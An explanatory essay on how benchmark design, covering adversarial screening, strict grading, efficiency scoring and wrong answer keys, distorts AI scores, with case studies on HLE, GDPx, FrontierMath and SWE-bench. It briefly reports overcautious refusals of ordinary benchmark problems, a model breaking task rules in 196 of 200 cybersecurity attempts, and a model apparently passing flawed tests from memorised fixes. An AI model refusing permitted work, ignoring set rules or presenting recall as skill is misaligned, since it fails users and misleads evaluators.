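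Relay-Bench is hard because its tasks are long, but Swayne tested models while building it and used the results to decide how long to make the tasks. When models did not fail a problem, he added more subproblems or merged it into a larger problem. This is a form of adversarial selection, although it does not require discarding any items. In principle, a designer could keep lengthening tasks until any model with less than perfect reliability scored close to zero.

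Swayne also disguised some of the problems. An automatic encoder added 7,813 characters of irrelevant "user preferences" and replaced each word, number and symbol with a three-letter code in angle brackets. The model received a dictionary and had to decode the prompt before starting, which took more than 10,000 substitutions in some of the longest problems. Some codes differed only in capitalization, to make them easier to confuse. A low score on such a problem is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't do the underlying mathematics.

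The three models gave 90 responses, of which 30 were correct, 20 were wrong, and 40 contained no final answer that the grading script could read. Two thirds of the failures therefore had no readable answer. Some models stopped early or hit a limit on tool calls. Claude Opus 4.7 refused all four encoded problems among the seven longest, which Swayne attributes to overcautious safeguards. Only one of its readable answers was wrong. With just 30 problems, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's score is wide, from about 27% to 61%. Longer tasks lower scores, but they cost more to write and run, so designers tend to include fewer of them, which makes the results noisier.

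### All-or-nothing grading

The same arithmetic applies to quality when scoring is strict. A grader checks a piece of work against a rubric, a list of criteria, and gives credit only if the work meets every one.

AA-Briefcase, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in June 2026, has 91 tasks drawn from office projects lasting several weeks. The model has to find what it needs in thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on individual criteria but met all the criteria on just 3% of tasks.

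If each task had 20 independent criteria, a model that met 84% of them would meet all 20 on only about 3% of tasks. The strict score alone can't distinguish work that is nearly right from work that is mostly wrong. However, no model got above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks, so although strictness lowers the headline score, the best work on about a third of the tasks really was poor. The Decoder reports that weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can be found only by combining several sources.

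Strict scoring is reasonable when one mistake can spoil the whole product, as an invented precedent can spoil a legal brief. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes such a rule for Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks. Three judges each decide whether the work meets every criterion, and the task's score is the share who say yes. Any material hallucination (an invented fact that matters) reduces the score to zero.

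Strict scoring, which passes a task only if every criterion is met, compounds the grader's errors as well as the model's. If a grader wrongly fails a satisfied criterion 2% of the time, perfect work on a 20-criterion task passes only 67% of the time, which is the highest score a model can expect. A panel of judges reduces the effect on any one task but doesn't remove it from the average. Strict scoring also gives criteria that few people care about as much weight as the central ones. A designer who uses it should also publish the average share of criteria met, which requires no extra grading because each criterion has already been checked.

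A low headline score can also come from a mix of scoring rules. The research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx on 2 November 2026. It tests models on long professional assignments in 11 fields, with a default limit of eight hours per task. Under30CEO describes one task that places the model in a mock private equity deal with about 2,000 files to search. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%.

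Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* describes the overall score as an equally weighted average over 11 fields, some graded pass-or-fail and others on a continuous scale. The 12% scored by Opus, the best model, therefore isn't quite the share of the work it completes, although Under30CEO presents it that way. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law and that only Carbon scored above zero in finance, so Opus's 12% combines two zeros with an average of about 15% in the other nine fields.

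According to Tamindir, SemiAnalysis found that refusals caused by safety filters had lowered the scores of Opus and Astra, and that Astra moves from third place to first if cybersecurity, biology and alignment are left out. In the alignment tests, the model broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. This scoring is also strict, because one broken rule is enough to count an attempt as a violation. A model that kept each of ten rules two times in three would break at least one in 98% of attempts. That would still be bad behaviour, but it is a different problem from ignoring the rules altogether.

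### Points for efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 does give partial credit, but very little of it. For each level that a model completes, the score is

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, the count for a better-than-average person among those who completed the level. Thinking is free, since only moves that affect the game count. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The designers chose the square because a simple ratio would give 50% for taking twice as long, which they considered too generous. They also cap the credit for beating the baseline, so that a lucky trick on one level can't dominate.

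Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's score, the second 2/15, and the fifth 5/15. Together the two rules produce the following results for a model that performs in the same way on every game:

| Levels completed in each game | As many actions as the baseline | Twice as many | Five times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
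| First three | 40% | 10% | 1.6% |
| All five | 100% | 25% | 4% |

So a model could win every game and still score 4%. A model could score around the 0.10% to 0.50% seen at release by slowly finishing only the tutorial levels, or by finishing a few games properly and failing the rest.

The table stops at five times the baseline because the official tests stop at about that point. To save money, ARC Prize ends a run on a level once the model has used five times the median number of actions humans took. The paper's example of a model taking 100 actions to a human's 10 would not normally occur on the official leaderboard, because the run would end sooner and the model would score nothing for that level. Levels come in sequence, so a model that runs out of moves also misses the later levels, where it might have done better. The designers call the loss negligible, which is true of the points on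 a single level, but the effect of missing later levels depends on how often that happens, which would have to be measured.

Squaring also makes the score sensitive to which player sets the human baseline. The Decoder reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten players. The revised paper uses the upper-median player among those who finished the level. If the second-best player needed 10 moves and the upper-median player 14, the new baseline would nearly double a model's score on that level for the same play.

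### Do sudden gains come from the model or the metric?

Researchers had already argued about whether scoring rules like these make progress look sudden. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected many examples in which scores stayed near zero or chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. On a set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

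Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric often produces the jump. A model writes a number as several tokens, small pieces of text, and exact-match grading gives credit only if all of them are right. Because the chances of error compound across tokens, steady progress on each token produces a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise in the score. When they graded the same kind of arithmetic by how many tokens needed correcting, the curves became smooth. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero scored slightly above it. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade.

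Wei, Tay and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that exact-match grading could hide gradual gains, but pointed out that some sharp rises occurred on classification tasks, where the model picks one option instead of having to get a sequence of tokens right.

Later work found that changing the metric doesn't make every jump disappear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tests, including MMLU, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, and this threshold remained with continuous metrics. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that training models directly on a task makes the jump appear in weaker models, and used this to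 predict some jumps. Models that all score near zero can therefore differ in ways that a suitable experiment reveals.

A jump produced by the metric can still matter. Someone who needs all 20 steps of a job done correctly gains a great deal when a model's reliability per step rises from 80% to 95%, even if no new ability has appeared. But the jump can't show whether anything abrupt happened inside the model. A designer can help address that question by releasing shorter versions of the same tasks. Models with success rates of 80% and 90% per step score 1% and 12% on 20-step tasks, but 33% and 59% on five-step tasks, where a modest number of items is enough to tell them apart.

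## How much screening lowers the first scores

For example, a model averages 50% on 100 candidate items because it solves the easier half 90% of the time and the harder half 10% of the time. A designer runs the model once and keeps only the items it fails, on average 5 of the easier ones and 45 of the harder ones. The model's score on those 50 items in that run is 0%, because the designer kept only failures. When the designer runs the model on them again, it solves about 4.5 of the easier items and 4.5 of the harder ones, so it scores 18%.

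The model's score falls from 50% to 18% because harder items now make up 90% of the test. It is still above 0% because some of the model's failures in the first run were bad luck. A designer who published the 0% as a baseline and later reran the model would report an 18-point gain, even though the model hadn't changed.

### The selection formula

Let p be the probability that the model solves a given item in one attempt. If attempts are independent, the model fails that item n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a designer who keeps only items with n failures, the model's expected score on a fresh attempt at the kept items is

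E[p(1 − p)ⁿ] / E[(1 − p)ⁿ]

where E is the average over the whole pool of candidates. The denominator is the share of the pool that survives screening. The numerator is the share that survives and that the model then solves. In the example above they are 0.5 and 0.09, which gives 18%.

A real pool has items of every difficulty. The Beta distribution can describe many such mixtures with two numbers, a and b. The density of items at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and the average of p is a/(a + b). Screening multiplies the density by (1 − p)ⁿ, which simply adds n to b. The expected score on the kept items is therefore

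a / (a + b + n)

With a = b = 0.5, the model averages 50% and is fairly consistent. It has less than a 10% chance on about a fifth of the items and more than a 90% chance on another fifth. Screening then has the following effect:

| Failures required | Share of pool kept | Expected score on kept items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 38% | 17% |
| 4 | 27% | 10% |
| 9 | 19% | 5% |

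Requiring one failure removes half the pool. Further requirements lower the score with smaller losses. Going from four required failures to nine halves the score again and removes only about a third of the remaining items. A designer with enough candidate items and computing time could require 49 failures, which would lower the score to 1% and leave 8% of the pool.

How far the score falls depends on how consistent the model is, which the sum a + b describes. Here are four pools on which a model averages 50% before screening:

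| Pool | After 1 failure | After 4 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Every item has p = 50% | 50% | 50% |
| a = b = 5 (most items near 50%) | 45% | 36% |
| a = b = 0.5 | 25% | 10% |
| a = b = 0.05 (nearly all items near 0% or 100%) | 5% | 1% |

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each item, screening removes the items it happened to solve, but it will still solve about half of the rest on a new attempt, so its score doesn't fall. If the model solves some items nearly always and the others nearly never, screening with a single attempt removes almost all the items it can solve. Two benchmarks with the same screening procedure and candidate items of the same quality can therefore start at very different scores.

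The same bias arises when designers select on people's judgements instead of a model's answers. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) analyses one case. Other researchers had built ImageNet-v2, a new test set meant to match the ImageNet photographs, but image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. To match the two sets, its builders had used the share of crowd workers who agreed that a picture showed the labelled object. With only a few workers per picture, that share is a noisy measurement. The new pictures came from a pool that was less clear on average, so a high measured share was often due to chance, and the chosen set was harder than it looked. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues attributed about 8 points of an 11.7-point drop to the selection and could not explain the other 3.6 or so. In both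 cases the remedy is to measure the chosen items again, because a designer can't use the same noisy result both to choose the items and to describe them.

### Models outside the screen

A second model, which took no part in the screening, solves each item with some probability q. Its expected score on the kept items is

E[q(1 − p)ⁿ] / E[(1 − p)ⁿ]

If q is independent of p, the numerator splits into E[q] × E[(1 − p)ⁿ], so a second model that averaged 50% on the whole pool still averages 50% on the screened items. If q equals p on every item, the second model's average falls to 25% after one failure, the same as the screening model's.

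Real pairs of models lie somewhere between, and for one required failure the position has a simple form:

second model's score = E[q] − Cov(p, q) / (1 − E[p])

The covariance Cov(p, q) is large when the same items are easy for both models and the same items are hard for both. If both models have the a = b = 0.5 pattern and r is the correlation between their success probabilities, the second model scores 50% − 25% × r. With r = 0.6 it scores 35%, while the screening model scores 25%. A leaderboard would show the second model ten points ahead, even though the two are equally good on the original pool.

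This matters most for claims about progress, because the models used for screening are necessarily older than the ones later compared with them. Part of the newer models' lead may come from screening that lowered only the older models' scores.

Adding screening models makes the effect harder to predict. Suppose six models get one attempt at each question, and a question is kept only if all six fail. If the models are statistical copies, this amounts to six attempts by one model, and with a = b = 0.5 each then scores 7%. If their strengths are unrelated, the other five failures carry no information about how a given model will do, and each scores 25%. The procedure is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from a description of it which score to expect.

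### The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam

All the HLE screening models with published scores got above zero on the finished test, even though they had failed its short-answer questions during screening. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* attributes this to chance, including lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and accuracy was higher on those.

After the screening, reviewers edited many questions, and o3-mini replaced GPT-4o as the grader. Both changes probably contributed to higher scores. If GPT-4o wrongly rejected an answer and o3-mini later accepted it, the tested model gained a point without changing its answer.

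Phan and colleagues give scores for eight models on the text-only questions, which allows a comparison between models inside and outside the screen:

| Model | In the screen | Reasoning model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | No | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | No | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | Yes | 6.6% |
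| o1 | Yes | Yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Yes | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | Yes | 13.4% |

The four models in the screen average 4.8% and the four outside it average 7.9%, but the gap mostly disappears when models of the same type are compared. Three of the four models outside the screen are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, while only one of the four in the screen is. Among the non-reasoning models, Grok 2, which was outside the screen, scores between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were in it. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, which was outside the screen, is 0.7 points ahead of o1, which was in it, and that difference is within the margin of error.

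The remaining model, o3-mini, scores well above the others. Its lead over o1 is concentrated in mathematics (18.6% to 7.4%) and physics (15.3% to 6.9%). The two are level in computer science, and o1 is ahead in chemistry and the humanities. If o3-mini had gained mainly because it wasn't used to screen the questions, the gain would presumably show up in most subjects. It is more likely that o3-mini is better at mathematics, which makes up 41% of HLE.

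The models that weren't used for screening did almost as badly as those that were, which suggests that the models share most of their failures. But screening could still have put the models used for it at a large disadvantage. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much stronger than Grok 2 on questions of this kind, screening could have lowered its score to roughly Grok 2's level. Measuring the disadvantage would require also comparing the two groups on similar, unscreened questions.

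The submission log gives a rough idea of how much the screen lowered scores. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 got through. If at least one model solved the question in each of the other 57,000, then some model was right in about 81% of attempts. There were at most six models, so the average model must have been right in at least 81/6, or about 14%, of attempts, and possibly several times that. On the finished test, the four screening models with published scores averaged about 5%. The 14% is a crude bound, since contributors resubmitted questions and reviewers later rejected more than half of what passed, but the gap suggests that the screen is a large part of why the first scores were low.

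Using the formula to work backwards from the scores is much less informative. If a + b = 1, o1's 7.8% implies a score of about 16% on the unscreened pool if the other five models' failures gave no information about o1, and about 55% if all six models were interchangeable. With a + b = 10, the same two assumptions give 9% and 12%. Unless the designer publishes more than the screened score, it is compatible with a wide range of unscreened scores.

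### An experiment with 18 screening models

The most thorough test of these effects is five years old and used models that are tiny by today's standards. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models, with between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, to filter the same test sets, then scored all 18 on every filtered version. Nobody can make this comparison with HLE, because it was screened only once, with one group of models.

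Phang and colleagues used four datasets. MNLI and SNLI are collections of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the three-way task that Adversarial NLI also uses. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers filtered the datasets with AFLite, which removes items that simple classifiers can predict from a model's embeddings. They changed it to train the classifiers only on the training data and then remove any test item that the classifiers predicted reliably. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test set.

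The researchers scored separate copies of the models, trained from scratch on the full training data, while the copies used for filtering had seen only a small part of it. They repeated the training and filtering three times and averaged the results. A model's low score on a set filtered with the same kind of model therefore can't be due to chance variation in one particular copy.

On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, where random guessing would score 33%. In general, the stronger the screening model, the lower every model scored. The models' success probabilities were strongly correlated, so removing the questions one model could answer also removed most of those the others could answer.

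Scores on the two common-sense tests fell less, and most models stayed well above chance even with the strongest filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that these tests were harder for the models to begin with, so the simple classifiers had more trouble identifying the easy items. The size of the effect thus depended on both the dataset and the screening model, so a designer can't apply an estimate from one benchmark to another.

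The weakest models were also an exception on three of the four datasets, where they did slightly better when the screening model was stronger. One explanation the paper offers is that weak models rely on simple shortcuts. A filter based on a weak model keeps the items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so all the weak models do badly on them. A strong model gets those items right, so a filter based on it removes them.

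Filtering also changed the models' rankings, especially on MNLI and SNLI. The order of the 18 models depended on which model was used for screening, even excluding cases where a model was tested on a set it had screened. Some of this is expected near the floor, because when all the models score between roughly 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places. On the two common-sense tests, where scores stayed higher, the stronger models still tended to rank above the weaker ones, though the exact order varied.

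Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test set with its rank on the set that a copy of it had filtered. Nearly all the models fell several places, except for the weakest ones, which had no room to fall, and none rose. If the changes were only noise, some models would have moved up, so this is good evidence that screening puts the screening model at a disadvantage beyond the difficulty that all the models shared.

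Five crowd workers had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and at least three had to agree on each item. The stronger the screening model, the lower the average agreement on the items its filter kept. Items removed in the first round had high agreement whichever model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the contested items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They note that filtering with a varied group of models might spread the handicap more fairly but would not solve this problem, because contested items were over-represented with every screening model they tried.

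They see a possible use for such items if designers collect more labels and ask models to predict how people's answers divide. An ordinary accuracy score suits these items poorly because it counts a model as wrong for giving the answer that two out of five workers chose.

Most of the 18 models shared one design, built to classify text, and the paper did not include GPT-3. No comparably large experiment on frontier models seems to exist. The effects should have the same direction in frontier models, because it follows from the arithmetic of selection, but their size may differ.

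### When people write the items

The same paper covers Adversarial NLI, where crowd workers wrote statements to fool a particular model. Phang and colleagues trained their models on MNLI and SNLI but not on the adversarial data. On the first round's items, about half of the models scored at chance and the stronger ones did significantly better. On the second and third rounds, most scored at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did noticeably better.

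RoBERTa-Large, the kind of model that workers had to fool in rounds 2 and 3, scored well below chance in those rounds. To do worse than guessing, a model must favor particular wrong answers, and the workers had looked for examples where RoBERTa did. This score measures how well the workers found RoBERTa's mistakes and is a poor guide to its ability.

Results were broadly similar on AdversarialQA, a reading test whose writers tried to fool three different models. Its questions were harder for all the models tested, and generally harder when the writers had worked against a stronger model. But almost every model still earned some credit. Phang and colleagues are cautious about drawing conclusions from either dataset, because only two of the models that writers had tried to fool, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among the 18 tested. Repeating the filtering experiment with human writers would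 mean paying people to write a new test for each screening model, which is presumably why nobody has done it at that scale.

### TruthfulQA's two halves

TruthfulQA comes closer to what a designer could publish routinely, since only part of it was screened with GPT-3. *Benchmark Inflation* reports that two GPT-3 models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, do significantly better on the unscreened part. Neither was used for the screening, so screening with one model seems to lower the scores of related models too.

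Screening may not explain the whole gap between the two halves. The designers modelled the unscreened questions on the screened ones, and imitations may be easier than the originals for any model. Testing an unrelated model of similar strength would help separate the two explanations. If it showed the same gap as the GPT-3 models, the unscreened questions would just be easier. If its gap were smaller, the difference would be the effect of screening on the GPT-3 models. Better still, the designers could have written all the questions first and chosen at random which ones to screen.

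### A check on newer models

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a check of this kind on models from 2025, though its screen works in the opposite direction. The benchmark tests in Japanese whether models refuse unethical medical requests, so refusing earns a high score. It includes a candidate question only if at least two of five screening models refused it. This should inflate the screening models' scores, for the same reason that keeping questions they fail lowers them.

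Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the same five families as the screening models with three models from other developers. On a safety scale from 1 to 10, the three models from other developers averaged 6.17. The Claude and GPT families scored well above that average (8.81 and 8.75), Qwen scored about the same, and Gemini and DeepSeek scored below it. Across models, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.30, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 30% of the time). Liu and colleagues conclude that the high scores of Claude and GPT reflect real differences between models.

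That may well be right, since a strong filter effect should have lifted all five families. But with only three outside models, the paper's 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the data are compatible with a bias of a whole point on a ten-point scale. The final test also used longer conversations that the designers built from the screened questions, which probably weakened any effect of the filter. The check is worth copying mainly because it is easy to run. It needs no new items, only a few models from outside the screen, preferably more than three.

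### What a designer should report

A designer should publish the screening models' names, versions and settings, along with how many attempts each model made and how many had to fail. The designer should also mark these models and their close relatives in the results table, and score them on fresh attempts with the same grader used for every other model. Phang and colleagues advise against using the screening models to measure difficulty at all.

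The designer can't work out the size of the effect from these details alone, as o1's range of 9% to 55% shows. Measuring it requires scores on an unscreened sample. The simplest way to get them is to set aside candidate questions at random before running any model on them, put them through the same human review as the rest, and score every model on both sets. With 300 unscreened questions, the standard error of a score is at most about 3 percentage points, which is small compared with a fall from 50% to 10%.

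Comparing the two sets of scores also distinguishes the kinds of bias. If all the models fall by similar amounts, the screen has mostly selected items that are hard for current models in general. If two models score the same on the unscreened sample but ten points apart on the screened one, the screen probably put the lower-scoring model at a disadvantage.

Designers who have already finished screening can recover part of this from their logs, without any new model runs. The share of distinct candidates that a screening model solved on its first attempt is an estimate of its unscreened score. If designers kept the rejected items, they could also estimate unscreened scores for later models. They would have to sample kept and rejected items in the proportions of the original pool and check the rejected items' answer keys, which reviewers usually will not have seen.

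## Wrong answer keys among the questions that survive

A model that finds the true answer to a question with a wrong answer key is still marked wrong. Screening therefore removes sound questions that models can solve but keeps nearly every question with a wrong key.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong keys. The screening models solve most of the 950 sound questions, so only 15% of those survive, about 142. Of the 50 with wrong keys, 95% survive, about 48. The other two or three are removed because a model makes the same mistake as the question's author. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 25% (48 of 190) because the screen removes most of the sound questions but few of those with wrong keys.

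The same calculation works for any starting point if it is written in odds:

odds of a wrong key after screening = odds before × (survival rate with a wrong key / survival rate of sound items)

In the example, the odds go from 1 to 19 before screening to 1 to 3 after it. The next table keeps the 95% and varies the other two numbers:

| Sound items that survive | 1% wrong keys at the start | 5% at the start | 10% at the start |
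|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| 15% | 6% | 25% | 41% |
| 5% | 16% | 50% | 68% |
| 1% | 49% | 83% | 91% |

A designer who wants very low first scores would choose a lower row in this table. In the pool where a model averaged 50%, requiring 49 failures in a row reduced the first score to 1% and kept 8% of the items. If 5% of the submissions had wrong keys, and the model never matched a wrong key, about 40% of the questions in the finished test would have wrong keys.

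HLE's screen let through about 19% of attempts, the same overall rate as in the example. Its error rate may still differ from the example's 25%, because nobody knows how many submissions had wrong keys, and because human review followed the screen. If reviewers pass wrong-key questions half as often as sound ones, the odds of a wrong key halve to 1 to 6, which lowers the share from 25% to 14%. HLE's reviewers typically spent a few minutes per question, which may not be enough to achieve even that.

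### What wrong keys do to scores

If 25% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver scores about 75%. Low scores fall by far fewer points, since a model that solves 4% of the questions with correct keys scores 3% instead of 4%. Wrong keys therefore explain little of a near-zero first score, at least directly.

Wrong answer keys matter much more as scores rise. If a quarter of the keys are wrong, a model that improves from 40% to 80% on the sound items will only appear to rise from 30% to 60%, so a quarter of its progress is missing. Later, the best models might all score between 72% and 75%. The test is then saturated, because they have solved nearly all the sound items, but anyone who takes 100% as the ceiling will think progress has stalled and look for some ability that the models lack.

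### Two audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, checked HLE's chemistry and biology questions in 2025. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading. It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. HLE's organizers ran their own checks, put the error rate at 18%, and revised their preprint. Some of the gap probably reflects judgement, because specialists who rely on different papers can disagree about whether an answer is misleading. Even the 18% error rate is high compared with the first scores on the test, which were below 14%.

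In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 public questions. They work at Alibaba, which builds the Qwen models and so has a stake in how HLE ranks them.

In the first stage, they looked for questions that were usable without changes. Outside specialists judged the problem, the answer and the explanation separately. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, and the team compared the models' answers with the key. Internal experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted only the 668 questions in which they found no fault with either the problem or the answer.

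In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable, without changing what each question was meant to test. Models suggested further repairs, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labeled "uncertain" because the experts disagreed or because settling the answer would have taken specialist knowledge or outside references that the team didn't have. Many of these come from engineering and the humanities.

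It would be wrong to conclude that 1,143 questions had bad keys. Some needed only a better explanation, which has no effect on scoring. Zhai and colleagues therefore give separate results for the questions where they changed the problem or the answer. They used text-only questions and averaged five attempts per model:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
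|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The paper reports that eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions. Its main table lists only seven models, one of which gained 11.5 points. Some of the gains in the text differ slightly from those in the table, and Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max have identical original scores in both columns, which looks like a copying error. These discrepancies don't change the main finding, since every model gained a great deal on the changed questions.

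The table can also be used to estimate how common scoring errors were. If a model's score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, its overall gain divided by its gain on the changed questions equals the changed questions' share of the test. This share is about 26% for five of the seven models. It is partly luck that this is so close to the 25% in the invented example, but errors on this scale are clearly possible in a screened benchmark.

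The repaired questions also suggest that the screen was responsible. A question with a wrong key can survive the screen without being hard, so after repair it should be easier than the questions that survived because they were hard. By the same calculation, Grok 4.1 solves about 24% of the unchanged questions and 43% of the repaired ones, while GPT-5.2 solves about 40% and 52%. All seven models do better on the repaired questions, though the difference for Gemini 3 Pro is only about one percentage point.

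The team's repair method could have produced the same pattern. Models helped find the errors and draft the corrections, so the revised keys may lean towards answers that models tend to give. The team also repaired questions only in subjects where it could check the answers reliably, and those subjects may be easier for models.

Some corrections are beyond dispute, such as the one to an algebraic geometry formula that failed when the experts tried it on small cases. Others are less clear. In speculative decoding, a fast model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each token. One question asked what share of tokens the second model would accept if the two models were identical. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics processors round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer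 who has run this check might well defend the original.

Despite the conflict of interest, the published figures give little sign that the revision favoured Alibaba. Qwen3-Max gained about as much as most of the others, and the seven models stayed in the same order apart from the tie. The gaps between them did change, with DeepSeek-V3.2 going from 5.1 to 1.8 points behind Qwen3-Max.

### FrontierMath had errors without a screen

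FrontierMath is a useful comparison because no filter against models is known for its first three tiers. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags before it changed any scores. The new version followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI, it addressed errors in 42% of problems:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
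|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Tier 4's authors had a cash incentive to defeat OpenAI's o4-mini, yet its error rate was no higher than that of the other tiers. With only 50 problems, this is weak evidence that the incentive did no harm. The 43% in Tiers 1–3 is more informative, because it shows that a benchmark can have a great many errors with no screen at all. Problems that take a specialist hours or days are hard to write correctly and expensive to check. The same is true of HLE, so the screen probably isn't to blame for all of its errors either. (The 42% may also include mistakes that didn't affect the answer.)

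backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, much as in HLE-Verified. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". That wording invites a misreading. When a corrected key raises an old model's score, the model is no better than before, and only scores from the same version can show a gain in ability.

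### Software tests that reject working code

A test that grades code can be wrong in more ways than a numerical answer can. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and must produce a change that passes hidden tests. The project's developers wrote most of these tests to check their own solution. OpenAI found that some of the tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 it had engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

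Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

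In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One task is to make a program recognize Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three bugs, but its description covers only one, and models often fix that bug but fail the tests for the other two. The remaining seven had various other problems.

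The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. If the other 362 are sound, about 16% of all 500 tasks are flawed. In that case, the 138 include all 82 flawed tasks but only 56 of the 418 sound ones, or 13%. This is a real example of the screening effect, since picking tasks that o3 often failed raised the flawed share from 16% to 59%.

A ceiling of about 84% would also explain most of the slowdown, since a model at 80.9% would have only about three points left to gain. A model can exceed the ceiling, though, if it has seen the official fix and knows which function name the tests expect. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't ask for, along with the software version that introduced it.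 OpenAI then got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce fixes or task descriptions from memory. A right answer on a flawed task may therefore reflect memory more than skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, which it later audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in this audit,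 so the true number could be higher.

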